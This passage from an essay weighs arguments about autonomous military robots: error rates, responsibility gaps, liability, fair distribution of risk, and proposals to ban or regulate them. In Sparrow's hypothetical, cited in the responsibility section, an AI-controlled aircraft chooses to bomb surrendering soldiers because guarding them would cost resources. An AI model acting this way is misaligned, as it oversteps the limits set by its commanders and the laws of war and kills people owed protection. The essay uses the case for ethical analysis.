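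But the army may still want to protect the machine, which by the report's figures may cost anywhere from $100,000 to millions of dollars and could be captured. Lin and colleagues admit that these are reasons to let robots defend themselves, and that doing so conflicts with having them hold their fire. How far a robot holds its fire will therefore depend on how willing its owners are to lose it.

### What a lower error rate proves

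Robots that make fewer mistakes than soldiers could still harm more civilians if armies use them for more attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 4 of every 100 attacks and robots in 2 of every 100. If robots are so cheap that an army makes 300 attacks with them in a war where it would have made 100 with soldiers, the number of wrongful hits rises from 4 to 6, even though nobody has started an additional war.

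For any attack that would have happened anyway, the robot is still the better choice. If soldiers had carried out all 300 attacks, they would have made 12 wrongful hits. But the comparative standard measures only the error rate and does not account for the number of attacks. With half the error rate, robots reduce the total number of wrongful hits only if the army makes fewer than twice as many attacks as it would with soldiers. The extra 200 attacks might be justified if they shortened the war, but this would need a separate argument.

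An average also doesn't show who suffers from the errors. If a robot's software mistakes a common farm tool for a rifle, most of the people it wrongly hits may be farmers, and every robot with the same software will repeat the mistake until someone corrects it.

Sparrow has a more basic objection to the comparative standard. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no excuse that other soldiers kill three. Soldiers can be expected to obey the rules completely, even if few armies ever do. On this view, sending a machine that will predictably break the rules is defensible only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters.

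Sparrow is right that a good average doesn't excuse a particular wrong. But a commander who sends soldiers can also predict that some of them will break the rules, and Sparrow doesn't think this makes it wrong to send them. If the commander has to send either soldiers or a robot, and the robot would harm fewer civilians, it is hard to see why the commander should choose the soldiers. The comparative standard is therefore reasonable for choosing between two ways to carry out the same attack, but it can't justify the attack itself.

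### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's main argument would apply even to a robot that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. It builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. Nagel holds that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at that person as a subject who could recognize the attitude behind it. A soldier can have this relationship even with an enemy he kills, because he recognizes the enemy as a combatant and would have to spare him if he were not one. Sparrow argues that this relationship seems to be missing when a robot selects the target, because in a sense nobody has decided that this person should die.

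As Sparrow acknowledges, this version of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool, the relationship that matters is between the target and the officer who launched the robot. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away. When soldiers lay a mine, it isn't even settled whom it will kill. People are often uneasy about such weapons, but not all of them are considered unethical in war.

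This reply fits how Lin and colleagues describe military robots, as machines that only pursue goals others have given them. Sparrow answers that the more a robot's defenders praise its ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to see the robot as a mere tool. This is a fair criticism of some of the enthusiasm for robots, but Sparrow concedes that at least some planned weapons will probably have no agency.

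He therefore turns to convention, arguing that whether treatment is respectful depends partly on what a society considers respectful. Mutilating a dead enemy, for example, causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets this as a belief that using robots to kill people treats them like vermin.

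Sparrow admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics of these weapons might like. Conventions change, and people may get used to robots as they got used to missiles. The hostility in the survey may also have other causes, such as fear that the machines will malfunction, which better engineering could reduce. If a robot would spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed, the insult to enemy combatants has to be serious enough to outweigh those lives for the objection to hold. Sparrow gives a reason to think there is an insult, but not that it is that serious.

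### Whether robots need to kill at all

Wood accepts nearly everything that Arkin claims for robots but, unlike Arkin, concludes that better robots are harder to justify designing to kill. If a robot aims better than any soldier, processes information faster and can take risks that no person should have to take, it can usually stop an enemy without killing him, for instance by shooting him in the knee. The laws of war forbid weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and a death that brings no military advantage is unnecessary.

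Wood accepts that killing will sometimes be the only way to achieve an important aim. In those cases the robot could ask a human for permission, and would no longer be fully autonomous at that moment. He objects to machines that decide to kill on their own, not to autonomous weapons in general.

The 2008 report also mentions robots with nonlethal or less lethal weapons, but as a temporary precaution until the machines have proved reliable. Wood's argument reverses this order, because reliability makes it possible to avoid killing. His argument is an effective reply to the claim that *jus in bello* might demand lethal robots. At most, the first three premises and the robot's lack of a drive to preserve itself support using robots in place of soldiers, but they don't show that the robots should kill.

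The argument depends on whether wounding works as well as killing. A man with a shattered knee can still fire a rifle or set off a bomb, and he may die without medical care. Wood concedes that if lethal robots were more effective, the rule against unnecessary suffering would not forbid them as long as the added harm was proportionate. Asking for permission requires a working communication link, and armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where they can't rely on one.

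The argument is most persuasive for a robot that fires single shots at individual people. It hardly applies to the autonomous anti-tank missile that Wood recommends elsewhere for Ukraine, since it can't destroy a tank while trying only to wound the crew. Tanks are also the targets that Sparrow thinks a machine could most reliably identify. Wood's argument is stronger in a city, where a robot is more likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter, because a civilian it shoots by mistake is more likely to survive if the robot was not aiming to kill.

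## Who answers for a robot's killings, and whether to ban such weapons

Even a robot that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers will sometimes kill people it should have spared. A court can try a soldier who does this, but there may be nobody to try when a robot does it. Some philosophers think this alone makes the weapon unjust.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI detects that they are trying to surrender but has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI is in control.

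Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use a type of weapon in a just war only if someone is normally responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills, the only candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly take the blame.
4. So it is unjust to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow treats the first premise as part of *jus in bello*. Accepting responsibility for a killing is the least respect an army owes the person it kills, and the family is entitled to know who did it and why. If courts could find nobody to prosecute for war crimes, armies would also have less reason to avoid committing them. Sparrow allows for accidents, so a weapon fails only if deaths with nobody to blame are typical of it.

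Programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army has accepted the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares these programmers to parents, who don't answer for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate, since an officer who fires long-range artillery answers for the shells that go astray. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed in 2007, but not for machines that really choose their own targets, which shells don't do. The officer's orders influence what such a machine does without determining it, so Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choices.

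The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. A court could dock its wages, lock it up or have it scrapped, but Sparrow doesn't count this as punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that could move people to sympathy. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so there would be no point in sending it to die in a soldier's place.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that such a gap is possible. They act too independently for their officers to control them, but understand too little to deserve punishment. He expects robots to reach the same position and stay there for the foreseeable future.

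A rule that a person must approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow doubts that armies would keep to it, because battles are getting faster, enemies will attack the communication links, and a force that doesn't wait for approval will have an advantage. Approval may also mean little, since a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile has relied on the computer for the crucial judgment.

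### Blaming the commander

Lin and colleagues reply to Sparrow by name in the 2008 report. They argue that a military robot has a "slave morality", meaning that it chooses only how to pursue goals that people have given it. It is therefore a tool, and people are responsible for the tools they choose. The commanding officer who deployed the robot is to blame for its crimes, unless they result from bad programming or faulty manufacture that the officer didn't know about. They think this holds even for a robot that learns, because it may learn better ways to reach its goals but must not be able to rewrite the goals themselves, which include the laws of war.

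The two sides are partly talking about different machines. Sparrow is worried about a robot whose ends are in some sense its own, which Lin and colleagues say no army should build. But fixing a robot's goals doesn't remove the difficulty. The aircraft in Sparrow's example might have had only the goal of winning as efficiently as possible, and killed the prisoners as a means to it. Lin and colleagues would rightly say that the laws of war forbid this, but the robot also has to apply those laws correctly. A robot that has learned a bad way of recognizing surrender will break the law even if its goals never change.

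Abney later told Shaun Kahmann of Cal Poly's student newspaper, Mustang News, that if robots are programmed to learn, "we don't know what they're going to do, even in a restricted context". This remark helps Sparrow, who excuses the programmer for much the same reason.

Whether it is fair to blame the officer depends on the charge. If tests show that a robot attacks wrongly in 2 of every 100 cases and an officer sends it anyway, the officer can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk. But that is different from being held responsible for the murder of particular prisoners, which the officer neither ordered nor expected. If the risk was reasonable, the officer did nothing wrong, even though the robot killed prisoners.

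Lin and colleagues are less certain elsewhere in the report. They admit that simply holding the commanding officer responsible "may oversimplify matters", because a procurement officer or manufacturer may be at fault if inadequate testing missed a design problem.

### What legal liability can supply

In their chapter on law, to which Asaro contributed, Lin and colleagues start by treating a robot as an ordinary product, like a toaster. A manufacturer is negligent if it knew of a danger and didn't warn buyers, or if it failed to take proper care over a danger it should have foreseen. Their example is a toy robot that fires small plastic missiles that children choke on. A warning label might protect the manufacturer against a charge of failing to warn. Manufacturers usually answer a charge of carelessness by arguing that they did what the rest of their industry does. Lin and colleagues point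 out that this is little help with robots, because the industry hasn't yet worked out what proper care is, especially for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

Courts can also divide liability, for example by assigning 10 percent to one party and 90 percent to another. A robot might cause damage because a poor recognition algorithm misread the image from a poor camera, and a weak battery or the owner's instructions may have contributed too.

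The authors expect that as robots become more sophisticated, the law will treat some of them as quasi-agents, with some but not all of a person's rights and duties. Children already have this kind of status, since killing a child is murder but a child can't sign a contract. The law also recognizes diminished responsibility in people whose judgment is impaired, such as someone drugged against their will. And it has rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as an athlete's agent, whose signature binds the athlete. By analogy, whoever gives a robot permission to act for them would be legally responsible for what it does. The authors suggest making this explicit in a new law, but they worry that it could burden owners too heavily or protect manufacturers of bad designs.

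Corporations show that the law can punish something that isn't human. A court can fine a corporation or break it up, although Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly complained that corporations have "no soul to damn and no body to kick". Fines work because corporations exist to make money. A robot has a body but no fear of pain or death, so Lin and colleagues doubt that punishing it would achieve retribution, reform or deterrence. Destroying a robot that had killed someone would be a precaution, like putting down a dangerous animal, rather than a punishment. They largely agree with Sparrow on this point.

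Little of this supplies the moral responsibility that Sparrow demands. Damages compensate for a loss, but Lin and colleagues themselves say that a criminal deserves punishment whether or not the victim is compensated. If the aircraft's manufacturer paid the families of the dead prisoners, still nobody would have answered for the killing. Dividing the liability among five companies doesn't help either, because five small, excusable faults don't make any one person guilty of a war crime. Product liability also depends on victims being able to sue, and a family in a war zone will rarely be able to sue a foreign arms manufacturer.

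The law of negligence narrows the responsibility gap. Many wrongful killings by robots would involve real carelessness, such as a designer skipping a test or an officer using the robot in the wrong place, and these people would deserve both moral blame and liability for damages. The gap remains for killings that happen even though everyone took proper care.

### Simpson and Müller on fair risk

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that such killings could happen but deny that they make the weapon unjust. They first reject the comparison with child soldiers. When the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted children and armed them, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him were plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Similarly, a person who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible if the learner crashes. The comparison is convincing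 for robots that aren't ready for war, but it doesn't settle the case of a robot that has passed proper tests, because deploying that robot wasn't negligent.

For that case, the two philosophers borrow an idea from engineering. A bridge has a "tolerance level", which is how reliable it ought to be. It might have to last 100 years, withstand temperatures from −20 to +50 °C and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building it to survive such a flood would have wasted resources.

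They think the same should hold for robots. Regulators would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robots only in the conditions that level covers. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, the robots might still kill, say, one noncombatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

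So how reliable must a robot be? In place of Sparrow's question about responsibility, Simpson and Müller ask whether robots distribute risk fairly. They don't think it is enough to reduce the total number of deaths. Adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman, they imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. A government could respond in several ways:

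| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal cut | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than the equal cut, but it makes a million people less safe for the sake of the rest, which Simpson and Müller consider wrong. The unequal cut favors some people too, but it makes everyone safer. They think robots are acceptable if they work like the unequal cut. The attacker's soldiers escape the danger altogether, and the enemy's noncombatants must also be safer than they would be against human soldiers:

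r₂ < r₁

Here r₁ is a noncombatant's risk of unjust death from an all-human force's operations, and r₂ is the same risk from a force that includes robots. The army must also make r₂ as low as technologically feasible.

This test is stricter than the comparative standard in the 2008 report, which at its weakest allows an army to deploy robots that only match human soldiers. It also applies to an army's operations as a whole, so robots that make fewer errors per attack could still fail it if the army attacked more often.

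A lower chance of being killed is surely worth more to the people at risk than a guarantee that someone will take the blame. But the comparison with bridges is limited, because people who cross a bridge can usually hold their own government to account for its safety, while noncombatants on the enemy's side have no say over the government that sets the tolerance level. It is also hard to tell from a single death whether a robot meets its tolerance level, just as one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria drug is safe enough. Checking requires a count of attacks and wrongful deaths across a whole war, and the army that owns the robots is likely to hold the figures. A family might therefore never learn whether a death was a crime or an accident within the rules, though Sparrow thinks they are owed that answer.

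### Abney on a ban

Abney does not support a ban. In Kahmann's article he mentions "complete abolitionists", who think robots should never make lethal decisions, and says "We do not argue for that." He says the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group argues for "a set of tests" that a robot must pass before anyone gives it the capacity to kill. According to Kahmann, the robot would have to avoid killing civilians, understand the rules of war and be unlikely to fall into the hands of terrorists who could turn it against its owner. Abney is speaking for the group, but his own words are better evidence of his view than a report with three authors.

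The 2008 report is consistent with this, though more enthusiastic. Once capable robots exist and have trained properly in simulations, Lin and colleagues see "little moral justification to keep them sidelined". Until then, they would hold back deployment but continue research and development, because many of the risks they list seem to them too distant to justify a delay.

Their argument that a country would be at a disadvantage if it alone gave up robots does not apply to a treaty that also binds its rivals. Simpson and Müller, who also oppose a ban, reject the idea that states will inevitably build these weapons, citing the wide agreement to give up anti-personnel landmines under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, so it is weak evidence that the leading military powers would give up robots.

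Abney's proposal has its own problem if robots keep learning, because a test can only show how a robot behaved during that test. If nobody knows what the robot will do after it learns more, the army would have to stop it from learning in the field or keep testing it.

### A ban, a moratorium or regulated use

A ban would forbid machines from deciding to kill people, however well they performed. A moratorium would forbid this only until the machines had passed agreed tests. Regulated use would involve no general prohibition and would let armies use any weapon that met the required standards. Abney's position amounts to a moratorium on deployment.

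Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls for a "treaty banning killer robots" and wants new law "to ensure human control over force". In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned that civilians would be "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies" if states failed to act. Simpson and Müller note that Human Rights Watch used a version of Sparrow's argument against the weapons in 2012.

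The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) stated the principle most fully in its Berlin Statement. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website, quotes and defends the statement. The committee considers it "unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon the application of force" and wants at least one human being to be "personally responsible and legally accountable" for every decision to apply force.

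No weapon could satisfy this principle just by being accurate. The essayist, whose views ICRAC has not endorsed, admits that the principle doesn't follow from existing law, and that worries about accuracy alone would support regulation more than a ban. The deeper fear is that machines could carry on a conflict beyond human control, whereas people can decide that there has been too much killing. That fear is more plausible for an army of robots than for a single anti-tank missile. The essayist also thinks a treaty would need an exception for guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because people can't react fast enough.

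ICRAC and Abney's group (Lin and colleagues) both want a human being to answer for what a robot does, but they disagree about whether that person may leave the decision to kill to the machine.

Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, argues against a ban. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that can't discriminate or attack proportionately, and Müller sees no reason in principle why robots couldn't comply. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so it would be hard to define which weapons a ban covers. Courts already fail to establish responsibility for many killings in war, and robots that record what they do would make war crimes easier to prove. He expects robots to reduce the suffering in wars, and to make war more likely only until the other side has them too.

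Müller would still regulate them strictly, with binding technical standards, and would make it a war crime to manufacture or distribute robots that don't meet those standards. He disagrees with Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator who called for a moratorium in 2013. But Heyns also thought robots might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers.

Müller's point about existing law is a good reply to campaigners who object only that robots are inaccurate. His point about recordings assumes that armies will hand them over. His prediction about war is the weakest part of his argument, because a rival may take years to catch up and some countries never will. Müller also concedes that the consequences would "certainly be bad" if killer robots became cheap and easy to make. This concession is important because copying software costs almost nothing and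 cheap drones are already common in the war in Ukraine. Standards for established arms manufacturers might do little to stop killer robots from spreading, though a ban might not stop them either.

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* offers a more detailed plan for regulated use, based on Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Experts would specify what each kind of weapon must be able to do. Britain's Brimstone missile, which can pick its own target within a set area, would need to distinguish tanks from passenger cars, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would need far more skill. Manufacturers would show in realistic trials that their weapons meet these requirements, without revealing their designs.

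But each state would certify its own weapons. Few states confirm that they regularly carry out these reviews, and a state can avoid one by calling a new weapon a modification of an old one. Abney's tests would have the same weakness if armies ran them. In practice his position is close to regulated use, since Simpson and Müller also want robots to pass thorough tests before use. The main difference is that a moratorium would bar the robots until there were agreed tests for them to pass.

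States have not agreed on any of these options, so for now each decides for itself whether its robots are fit to use. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took as a sign of broad support for international controls. States have discussed the issue since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At a conference on that treaty in Geneva, which ended on November 21, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but this fell well short of the binding ban that many of them wanted. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks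 aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).
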